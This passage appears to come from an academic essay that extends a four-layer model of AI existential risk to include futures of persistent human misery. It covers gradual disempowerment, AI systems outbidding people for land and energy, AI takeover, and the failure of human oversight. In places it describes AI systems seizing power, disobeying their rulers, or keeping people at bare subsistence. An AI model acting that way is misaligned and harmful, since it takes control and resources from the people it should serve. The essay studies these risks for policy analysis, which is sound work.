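Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people are still rich but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In the absolute case, they struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because companies stop maintaining supply chains that only people use. The calculation about land shows how relative disempowerment could become absolute even if total output doesn't fall.

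Redistribution might only move the problem elsewhere, because people who live on state payments depend on the government, while a government that lives on AI profits no longer depends on them economically. Payments might still continue, since many governments already support people who will never pay much tax. But those governments answer to voters whose work they also need, and nobody knows how they would behave if AI systems did all the work they needed.

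Gradual disempowerment doesn't fit neatly into any of the three futures in the naive model. People might still hold elections and own companies without being able to change anything important, so it would be unclear who controlled whom. They could then fall into poverty without anyone having intended it.

The survivors' welfare might be hard to assess. Kulveit and colleagues note that even if necessities became scarce, some goods could remain abundant, including pleasure-inducing drugs and virtual worlds full of artificial companions. Whether people in cramped rooms with these goods live badly depends on which theory of welfare is correct, as it does for the citizens of *Brave New World*.

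### Misery as a by-product

Even if AI systems clearly controlled humans, they could cause misery without intending it, as people do with farmed animals. Few people who buy cheap chicken want the birds to suffer, and farmers crowd birds together because it lowers costs. People foresee the suffering and tolerate it as a side effect. Kulveit and colleagues compare humans in an AI-run economy to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems that they neither understand nor influence.

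The comparison with farmed chickens shows that welfare can stay low for a long time without anyone intending it, but it doesn't show that AI systems would have any reason to farm people. Farmers keep chickens because people want meat and eggs. When cars and tractors replaced working horses, people bred far fewer horses rather than keeping the same number in worse conditions. Epoch AI expects that AI systems will eventually do more work than a person for the same energy, which would make human labour a poor reason to keep people alive.

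AI systems might also need human signatures to own property, or human hostages to protect themselves from other AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems might use people as a resource in cultural conflicts that those people hardly understand, and design content that exploits their weaknesses. These uses seem unlikely to last for thousands of years, because a society run by AI systems would eventually have little reason to care about human signatures or opinions.

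The comparison with farming fits artificial minds better because they could do useful work. Grey and Segerie imagine trillions of them performing computational labour under terrible conditions because this is efficient. That would be an enormous harm, but it wouldn't lower human welfare.

Wild animals are a closer comparison for humans whom nobody needs. People clear forests to grow crops without meaning to harm the animals in them. Some species die out, while others survive on land that nobody wants. Humans might similarly survive in cold or barren places, but perhaps only temporarily, because AI systems could later find a use for that land.

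### Slight concern for humans

The final step of the naive model is the assumption that AI systems would take the rest of humanity's resources after taking most of them. Svarc questions this. He accepts that AI systems may seek power because power helps with almost any goal. A father also needs some money and influence to care for his children, but it doesn't follow that more power is always worth what he would have to give up for it. AI systems could have many goals, including avoiding violence and deferring to people. States also have conflicting goals, but they don't usually destroy one another.

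Cappelen and colleagues agree that a powerful agent might care at least modestly about the welfare of others. But they think peace between states depends on deterrence, which requires roughly similar strength, and humans could not deter AI systems that were far more powerful. They add that conflict is more likely if people constantly destroy AI systems, take what they produce and frustrate their goals. They also suggest that if a fifth of the powerful AI systems shared human goals and all of the systems bargained peacefully, humans might keep about a fifth of the available resources. Humanity's share would be smaller if the AI systems fought, or if those on its side were weaker.

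AI systems that care only slightly about people could still keep humanity alive, because people need so little compared with what those systems might control. But if keeping everyone alive takes few resources, keeping everyone comfortable does too. Suppose it takes 1 unit of resources to keep humanity at subsistence and 5 units to give everyone a decent life. An AI system values each unit it keeps at 1, and it values giving people *x* units at *k* × ln *x*, where *k* measures how much it cares about them. Its best choice is to give them *k* units. People die if *k* is below 1, live badly if it is between 1 and 5, and live decently if it is 5 or more.

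If *k* could lie anywhere from a millionth to a million, with every tenfold range equally likely, it would have about a 6% chance of falling between 1 and 5. These figures are an illustration, but they support Cappelen and colleagues' view that AI systems are unlikely to stop at subsistence. The same reasoning makes comfortable survival fairly likely, so it gives no reason to expect extinction in particular.

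An AI system might keep people at subsistence because its developers trained it never to let humanity die out but failed to train it to protect people's welfare. It would keep humanity alive with as few resources as possible, which might mean a small population with little food and no freedom. Such a system would be partly aligned, but the result could be worse than if its developers had failed to align it at all.

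Population growth could also push incomes down to subsistence and keep them there. Epoch AI describes how this happened before the Industrial Revolution, when farmland was scarce and growing populations drove wages down. If incomes fall below subsistence, people starve, the population shrinks and incomes rise again. Sullivan and Hickel dispute that most people were extremely poor for most of the preindustrial period, but the mechanism is possible.

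Epoch AI argues that this would no longer protect people who compete with AI systems for work, because AI systems could accept wages on which humans would starve. The protection could return if AI systems left humanity a fixed area of land and took nothing more. Suppose the land could support 10 billion people comfortably or 100 billion at subsistence. A population of 10 billion growing by 1% a year would reach subsistence in about 230 years, without any further pressure from AI systems.

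### Decisive and accumulative risk

These routes also differ in how quickly the disaster happens. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks. A decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. The paper's main example is a superintelligent system that converts the world's resources into paperclips. An accumulative risk is the risk that many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some further event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

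A decisive catastrophe starts with a single superintelligent system whose influence spreads everywhere at once, whereas in an accumulative one, many AI systems damage different parts of society, and damage in one part makes the others more fragile. Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative case with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and basic income falls short because companies resist the necessary taxes. Fake videos and constant surveillance have destroyed trust. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents, markets crash, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

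The table combines this distinction with the two outcomes. The examples of nuclear winter and of AI systems that slowly gain power come from Cappelen and colleagues.

| | Extinction | Persistent low welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive | A superintelligent system kills everyone to obtain resources | A sudden nuclear escalation causes a nuclear winter, and the survivors live at subsistence |
| Accumulative | AI systems slowly gain power, then destroy humanity all at once | People lose their wages, then their political influence, and their incomes fall to subsistence |

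The example of accumulative extinction doesn't quite match Kasirzadeh's definition, because AI systems could gather power without causing smaller disasters on the way. Cappelen and colleagues also mention relatively weak AI systems that lead to human extinction over hundreds of years, which seems closer to what she has in mind. They say their original model already covers such cases, because it spans thousands of years and they count any system that causes extinction as powerful.

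Accumulative low welfare fits Vredenburgh's definition even less well, because it needs no final collapse. In her scenario, people live under surveillance and mass unemployment before the electricity fails. If no collapse followed and these conditions worsened for centuries, people could live very badly while their institutions kept running. Vredenburgh also describes a triggering event that causes a major loss of welfare, but poverty that deepens gradually could be just as bad without one.

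Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity or preventing recovery. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can disrupt economies everywhere. Her reply gives good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but much weaker reason to expect it to be permanent, because the survivors might rebuild with simpler and less connected systems.

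### Which routes could last

A low-welfare future can end if people recover or die out, so it will last only if both remain unlikely. A 5% chance of each per century would end it as quickly as a 10% chance of recovery alone.

| Route | How people might recover | How they might die out |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear winter | The climate improves and the survivors rebuild | Harvests fail for too long |
| Rule by a small group with AI | The rulers quarrel, relent or lose power | The rulers stop feeding people they don't need, or their AI systems turn on everyone |
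| Low wages with minimal transfers | Voters or protesters win larger payments | Payments stop, or food becomes too expensive |
| AI systems that keep people alive as cheaply as possible | Someone corrects the systems' goals | The systems abandon the rule that protects people |
| A growing population on a fixed area of land | People have fewer children | AI systems take the land |

Nuclear winter is the least likely of these to last. The soot would clear in far less than a thousand years, and the survivors would still have books, tools and scrap metal. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis that estimates an extremely low probability of collapse without recovery. A second disaster could restart the decline, but the AI systems that caused the first war would probably have lost their factories and power supplies too.

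Low wages alone would probably not cause lasting misery. People whose only income is a wage below subsistence starve, so they can survive in poverty only if someone pays them enough to stay alive but too little to live well. If output were thousands of times today's level, a government that needs votes would face strong pressure to pay more. Lasting poverty of this kind is therefore much more plausible if people have already lost their political influence.

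Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would let this happen without resisting. He criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that worsens the damage but none that slows it. People also react to what they expect. Customers who expect a bank to fail may cause the failure by withdrawing their money, and workers who expect AI to make them poor may organise against it before it does. Jedlička concludes that gradual scenarios could branch, reverse or change abruptly.

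Such resistance has a mixed record. Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in a whole field, and say it has usually only caused delays. The Luddites failed to stop textile machinery in nineteenth-century England, but a New Jersey law that arose from fears about automation still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. AI also becomes harder to remove once it is widely used. Jedlička's objection is strongest for the early years, when companies and governments still need people, and much weaker once AI systems can do the work and suppress the protests.

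Rule by a small group is more likely to last than most of the other routes, since AI could prevent the revolts and strikes that threatened earlier regimes. But the rulers could still quarrel with one another, and their successors might be kinder. The rulers would also need their AI systems to remain obedient for centuries. If the systems stopped obeying, they would end up in control, and human welfare would again depend on whether they had any concern for people.

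A growing population on a fixed area of land could also stay poor for a very long time without any ruler enforcing it, because population growth would normally lead to hunger. Whether this happened would depend mostly on birth rates, which have fallen in nearly all rich countries. But if a few groups kept having large families for religious or cultural reasons, and their children did the same, those groups would eventually become the majority and the population would start to grow again.

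## How the wider definition changes the estimate of risk

Cappelen and colleagues estimate P(doom) by first considering how humanity might survive. A future of persistently low welfare is one way of surviving, so their method makes it fairly easy to work out how counting low welfare would change the estimate.

### The four-layer model

Cappelen and colleagues compare humanity's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a disaster gets through only if it finds a hole in each one. Their model has four slices, or layers, one for each survival story:

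1. Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful, which means powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival.
2. Cultural plateau: humanity bans research that would make AI systems extremely powerful.
3. Alignment: extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals prevent them from destroying humanity.
4. Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any extremely powerful systems that aim to destroy humanity.

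They see a weakness in each layer. Companies keep putting money and talent into making AI more capable. A ban would need worldwide agreement, even though each country could gain by continuing to develop AI. Scarce resources and human attempts to control AI systems could bring the systems' goals into conflict with ours. Oversight would have to work for thousands of years, so even small risks would add up. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing fatally each year, humanity would have only about a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 years.

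P(doom) is the probability that all four layers fail:

P(D) = (1 − *t*)(1 − *c*)(1 − *a*)(1 − *o*)

Here *t* is the chance of a technical plateau, *c* is the chance of a ban if there is no technical plateau, *a* is the chance of alignment if both plateaus fail, and *o* is the chance that oversight works if everything else has failed. Because each chance already takes the earlier failures into account, the formula doesn't assume that the layers are independent. Cappelen and colleagues work through five sets of estimates:

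| Chance that the layer works | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Cultural plateau | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Alignment | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Oversight | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| P(doom) | 0.0001 | 0.0625 | 0.216 | 0.4788 | 0.6561 |

The pessimist's P(doom) is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a difference in the chance of survival. The strong optimist gives humanity a 99.99% chance of surviving and the pessimist gives it 34%, so their survival estimates differ by a factor of about three.

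They consider the strong optimist unreasonably confident and think P(doom) is probably at least 5%. Even someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance of success must also give alignment and oversight a combined 75% chance of success if both plateaus fail, or P(doom) will be higher than 5%.

*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025), a commentary on the model, argues that people with no evidence either way should give doom a higher probability than the layers first suggest. For example, their estimate can rise depending on what they treat as equally likely. If each layer has an even chance of working, P(doom) is 6.25%. If the five final outcomes (doom and the four survival stories) are equally likely instead, P(doom) is 20%. Ignorance alone is not a reason to choose one assumption over the other.

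### Adding low welfare to the model

Vredenburgh thought that low welfare "can easily be incorporated into the model", and the arithmetic is indeed simple. Let D be doom as Cappelen and colleagues defined it, which is extinction, near-extinction or loss of autonomy. Let ℓ be the chance that AI leads to a persistent low-welfare future if D does not happen. The risk on the welfare-inclusive definition is then

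P(D) + (1 − P(D))ℓ

Nobody has a well-supported estimate of ℓ, so the table shows three assumed values.

| | P(D) | Wider risk if ℓ is 1% | Wider risk if ℓ is 5% | Wider risk if ℓ is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.01% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Moderate optimist | 6.25% | 7.2% | 10.9% | 25.0% |
| Alignment fan | 21.6% | 22.4% | 25.5% | 37.3% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 47.9% | 48.4% | 50.5% | 58.3% |
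| Pessimist | 65.6% | 66.0% | 67.3% | 72.5% |

The wider definition raises optimists' estimates the most, proportionally. With ℓ at 5%, the strong optimist's estimate rises about 500-fold, the moderate optimist's rises by three quarters, and the pessimist's hardly changes. The pessimist already expects doom in most futures, so fewer futures remain in which people could survive but live badly. Under the wider definition, the risk can't fall below ℓ, however confident someone is that humanity will survive.

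Cappelen and colleagues would probably choose a value well below 5%, since they find it hard to see how lasting misery could arise without AI systems intending it. But their model covers a few thousand years, and small annual risks of low welfare add up, as they do for oversight. Over 3,000 years, a 5% chance equals a constant annual chance of about 1 in 58,000. The annual risk is unlikely to be constant, however, and most of the danger may come in the decades when people first hand over work and power to AI systems.

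Some futures are easy to count twice. If people live wretchedly because AI systems control every part of their lives, they have lost their autonomy, and D already includes that outcome. D also includes futures in which people live wretchedly for a thousand years and then die out within the period the model covers. Suppose the alignment fan thinks there is an 8% chance of persistent low welfare in total, but five of those eight percentage points involve loss of autonomy. Only the other three points are new, so adding them to a P(D) of 21.6% gives a total of 24.6%. Adding all eight would give 29.6%, which counts five points twice. In the formula, ℓ would be 3 divided by 78.4, or about 3.8%.

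### Different chances in different survival stories

A single value of ℓ does not account for which layer saved the survivors. Each layer only has to prevent doom, and some leave much more room for low welfare than others.

Vredenburgh argues that a technical plateau, though it might seem the safest scenario, doesn't remove risks that build up gradually. Systems too weak to destroy humanity could still make most people poor. A cultural plateau would stop new research but might leave existing systems in use, and the authority enforcing a worldwide ban could become oppressive.

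If alignment saves humanity, people live alongside extremely powerful systems whose goals only rule out destroying them. Such systems might help people flourish or keep them alive with as few resources as possible. Oversight could use so many resources that people have barely enough left to live on, and whoever runs it could gain enormous power over everyone else. Cappelen and colleagues even suggest that heaven and hell could be limiting cases of oversight, which means that people in hell count as having survived in their model.

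To allow for these differences, we can multiply the overall probability of each survival story by its own chance of low welfare, then add the results to P(D). The chances in the second column below are assumptions, and the other columns show each person's overall probability for each outcome.

| Outcome | Chance of low welfare | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
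| Technical plateau | 1% | 90% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 3% | 9% | 25% | 18% | 9% |
| Alignment | 5% | 0.9% | 12.5% | 36% | 8.1% |
| Oversight | 15% | 0.09% | 6.25% | 14.4% | 7.3% |
| Doom | Already counted | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 65.6% |
| **Wider risk** | | 1.2% | 9.1% | 26.2% | 67.5% |

Under the wider definition, the strong optimist's estimate of risk is only 1.2%, because nearly all of their optimism comes from expecting a technical plateau, where low welfare is assumed to be rare. Including low welfare raises the estimate most for the alignment fan, by 4.6 percentage points, because they expect humanity to survive mainly by living alongside extremely powerful AI systems. The effect of the wider definition therefore depends on why someone is optimistic as well as how optimistic they are.

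These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If Vredenburgh is right about gradual damage and the chance of low welfare under a technical plateau is 10% instead of 1%, the strong optimist's estimate of risk under the wider definition rises to 9.3%. For anyone who expects AI progress to stall, the most important thing to estimate is how much harm fairly ordinary AI systems could do over a long period.

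### Upper and lower bounds

Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, points out that the four-layer model gives an upper bound on P(doom). The traditional method is to describe ways AI could destroy humanity and estimate how likely they are. This method underestimates the risk if it leaves out one of those ways, while the survival-story method overestimates the risk if it leaves out a way to survive.

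Dung's main example is the fifth survival story, in which rival AI systems hold one another in check. This could work even if none of them shared human goals. Similarly, no human has yet destroyed humanity, partly because no individual has the power and large groups struggle to coordinate. If the moderate optimist gave this story a 50% chance of saving humanity once the other four had failed, their P(doom) would fall from 6.25% to about 3.1%.

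Adding a catch-all category for every other way to survive would make the list complete, but Dung doesn't think it would help, because nobody can sensibly estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of. He recommends using both methods, one to give a lower bound and the other an upper bound. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong.

Cappelen and colleagues accept the point in principle but doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their method to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party by considering illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter. The friend could stay away for some other reason, but that would be surprising, because we know why people usually miss parties.

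The comparison with missing a party is not very reassuring, because we have seen thousands of people miss parties but have no experience of humanity surviving extremely powerful AI. Dung also found a survival story that the original list did not clearly include, which suggests there may be others.

Including low welfare complicates the problem, because we estimate ℓ by thinking of ways people could survive and live badly, and overlooking one makes ℓ too low. The wider estimate then combines a P(D) that may be too high with an ℓ that may be too low, so it is no longer an upper or a lower bound. Suppose the moderate optimist starts with a P(D) of 6.25% and an ℓ of 5%, which give a wider risk of 10.9%. If better lists of scenarios would have given 3.1% and 15%, the wider estimate should have been about 17.7%.

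One way to restore the upper bound is to require each story to describe how humanity survives and lives tolerably well. Alignment, for example, would require AI systems to spare people and leave them enough for a decent life. Overlooking such a story would then make the estimate too high, as in Dung's original argument.

### What researchers have been asked

The research group AI Impacts runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers. In 2023 it asked them for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

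AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median answer to the same general question had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published in leading academic venues. About 10% responded, and 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the most advanced AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less in these venues. The answers were also more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them.

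The question is fairly close to D, since severe disempowerment would usually involve a loss of autonomy. It might also include some futures in which people keep their personal freedom but lose political control, which Cappelen and colleagues exclude. It would probably leave out futures in which people run their own affairs but are permanently destitute. If we treat the 2024 median as P(D) and assume an ℓ of 5%, the wider risk is 14.5%. Low welfare then adds 4.5 points, nearly as much as the median rose between the two surveys.

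AI Impacts also asked researchers to divide probability among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the worst category was "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023 the median probability given to this category was 5%. Even among researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

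A thousand years of misery could go in the "extremely bad" category, because extinction is only an example of that category. But someone who reserves it for outcomes as bad as extinction might put a thousand years of misery under "bad". We can't tell from the answers which futures respondents had in mind, so we can't subtract one survey result from another to estimate ℓ. AI Impacts treats the similar answers to its different questions as a sign that the result is robust. But the answers would also be similar if most respondents thought of extinction each time.

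The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in the survey because he thought many of the questions assumed the perspective of people worried about existential risk. He objected in particular to questions that told respondents to assume that machines would outperform humans, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports. Asking directly about low welfare could raise a similar problem, because describing a miserable future in detail may make it seem more likely.

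The estimate also depends on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard University, the audience answered a version of the AI Impacts question, and their mean estimate was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the gap between this audience and the researchers to the audience having chosen to attend, changes to the wording and answer format, and the progress of AI since 2023. That gap is much larger than the effect of adding an ℓ of 5%.

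*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks over the next five years. They judged that, if AI development continued as usual, 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. Severe poverty would cause both, but a five-year forecast can't show whether the poverty would last.

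AI Impacts has also asked researchers what worries them about the next thirty years. Portfolio reports that between 69% and 72% found authoritarian control of populations and growing inequality substantially or extremely concerning, compared with 46% for a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals. Tyranny and inequality are also among the more plausible causes of lasting low welfare, but people can worry about inequality without expecting it to ruin most lives for a thousand years.

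None of these surveys included a question about how likely humanity is to survive AI, keep its autonomy and still live very badly for many generations, and no published survey appears to have done so. A useful question would specify that humanity avoids extinction, near-extinction and loss of autonomy, so that the answer could serve as ℓ. It would also need to define how low welfare must be, for how many people and for how long.

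### From probability to expected loss

Some decision rules depend on whether a probability passes a threshold. Vredenburgh discusses the precautionary principle, which says roughly that decision-makers shouldn't choose a policy with a high enough chance of very serious harm. If the threshold were 10%, the principle would require a ban on powerful AI under the moderate optimist's estimate of 10.9% using the wider definition, but not under the original estimate of 6.25%.

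Vredenburgh thinks the principle may not work well here, because each new AI system adds very little risk. A regulator could allow every system if it considered them one at a time, but might ban them if it considered them together. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the total risk must eventually pass whatever threshold we choose. They add that we should count the effect of this year's development on future choices, since AI becomes harder to remove as society comes to depend on it. Under the wider definition, the total would pass the threshold sooner. If P(D) started at zero and rose by half a percentage point a year, adding an ℓ of 5% would bring the 10% threshold forward by more than nine years.

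This kind of threshold treats every outcome above it as equally serious, so to compare projects we also need to know how much would be lost. The table uses the moderate optimist's estimates, with ℓ at 5%. A good future is worth 100, and a future after doom is worth 0.

| Value of the low-welfare future | Expected loss from doom | Expected loss from low welfare | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
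| 99, because humanity recovers and has a long future | 6.25 | 0.05 | 6.3 |
| 20, because most lives are poor for ever | 6.25 | 3.75 | 10.0 |
| −50, because misery outweighs everything good | 6.25 | 7.03 | 13.3 |

The wider risk is 10.9% in every row, but the expected loss is more than twice as large in the last row as in the first. In the first row, including low welfare makes the probability much more alarming but gives someone who wants to maximize total value almost no reason to change their priorities. In the last row, low welfare adds more to the expected loss than doom does, even though it is less likely.

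The chance of low welfare also affects how much we gain by preventing extinction. If survivors have a 5% chance of a future worth 20 and otherwise a future worth 100, survival is worth 96 on average. If the chance of the poor future is 50%, survival is worth only 60. If the poor future were instead worth −50, survival would be worse than extinction on average once the chance of that future exceeded two thirds.

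William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse separate surviving from flourishing in *Better Futures* (2025). In a simple version of this idea, the expected value of the future is the chance that humanity survives multiplied by how good the future would be if it did. If the chance of survival is 90% and the average future after survival achieves 40% of what is possible, the expected value is 36% of the best possible future. Raising the chance of survival by five percentage points increases this to 38%, while raising the quality of the future by five points increases it to 40.5%.

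For the pessimist, who gives humanity only a 34% chance of survival, raising that chance by five points is worth slightly more than raising the quality of the future by five points. Optimists about survival therefore have more reason to work on quality, if both kinds of progress are equally hard. They may not be, since a project that prevents a specific accident could be much easier than one that improves the next million years.

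Preventing lasting misery is only a small part of improving the future in this sense. If survivors have a 5% chance of a future worth 20 instead of 100, that risk reduces the average value of survival by four points. If the average future achieves only 40% of what is possible, most of the shortfall could come from futures that a welfare-inclusive definition leaves out, in which people live comfortably but achieve far less than they could have.

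The EA Forum's 2025 Existential Choices debate asked whether it was better to use additional resources to reduce the chance of extinction or to increase the value of futures in which humanity survives. Work against low welfare belongs to the second option, but under the welfare-inclusive definition it also reduces existential risk. Someone who prioritizes existential risk could therefore take either side, depending on which definition they use.

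### When reducing one risk increases another

A measure that makes extinction less likely can make lasting misery more likely. In a hypothetical case, a world authority enforces a ban on powerful AI through constant surveillance, which lowers P(D) from 20% to 10%. But the authority's power also raises ℓ from 5% to 20%, because people might never be able to remove it if it became cruel.

| | Without the authority | With the authority |
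|---|---|---|
| P(D) | 20% | 10% |
| Probability of low welfare without doom | 4% | 18% |
| Wider risk | 24% | 28% |
| Expected loss if the low-welfare future is worth 20 | 23.2 | 24.4 |
| Expected loss if the low-welfare future is worth 50 | 22 | 19 |

Someone who looks only at P(D) will support the authority, while someone who wants to minimise the wider risk will oppose it. Neither figure is enough to decide whether the authority is a good idea, because it reduces the expected loss only if the low-welfare future would be worth more than about 29. That depends on how bad people's lives would be in that future.

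The strategies Cappelen and colleagues discuss could involve similar trade-offs. If humanity's survival depends on alignment, they suggest treating AI systems as partners and giving them rights, which might make conflict less likely. But if those rights included owning land and bidding for energy, AI systems could price people out of things they need. Guaranteeing people a minimum share of resources before granting such rights could protect them.

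Cappelen and colleagues' most controversial suggestion is that preventing AI accidents can have a hidden downside, since an accident might persuade people to ban further research. In one scenario, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, there is no ban, and a more powerful system destroys humanity in 2040. Cappelen and colleagues do not propose causing accidents, but if one happens, they want campaigners to be ready to use it to win support for a ban.

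Waiting for accidents to lead to a ban could reduce the risk of a sudden AI takeover but do little about the gradual fall in welfare that concerns Vredenburgh, because there may be no dramatic accident until it is too late to repair the damage. A serious accident could also start such a fall by destroying infrastructure that people need. Anyone who hopes that accidents will lead to a ban should include that possibility in ℓ.
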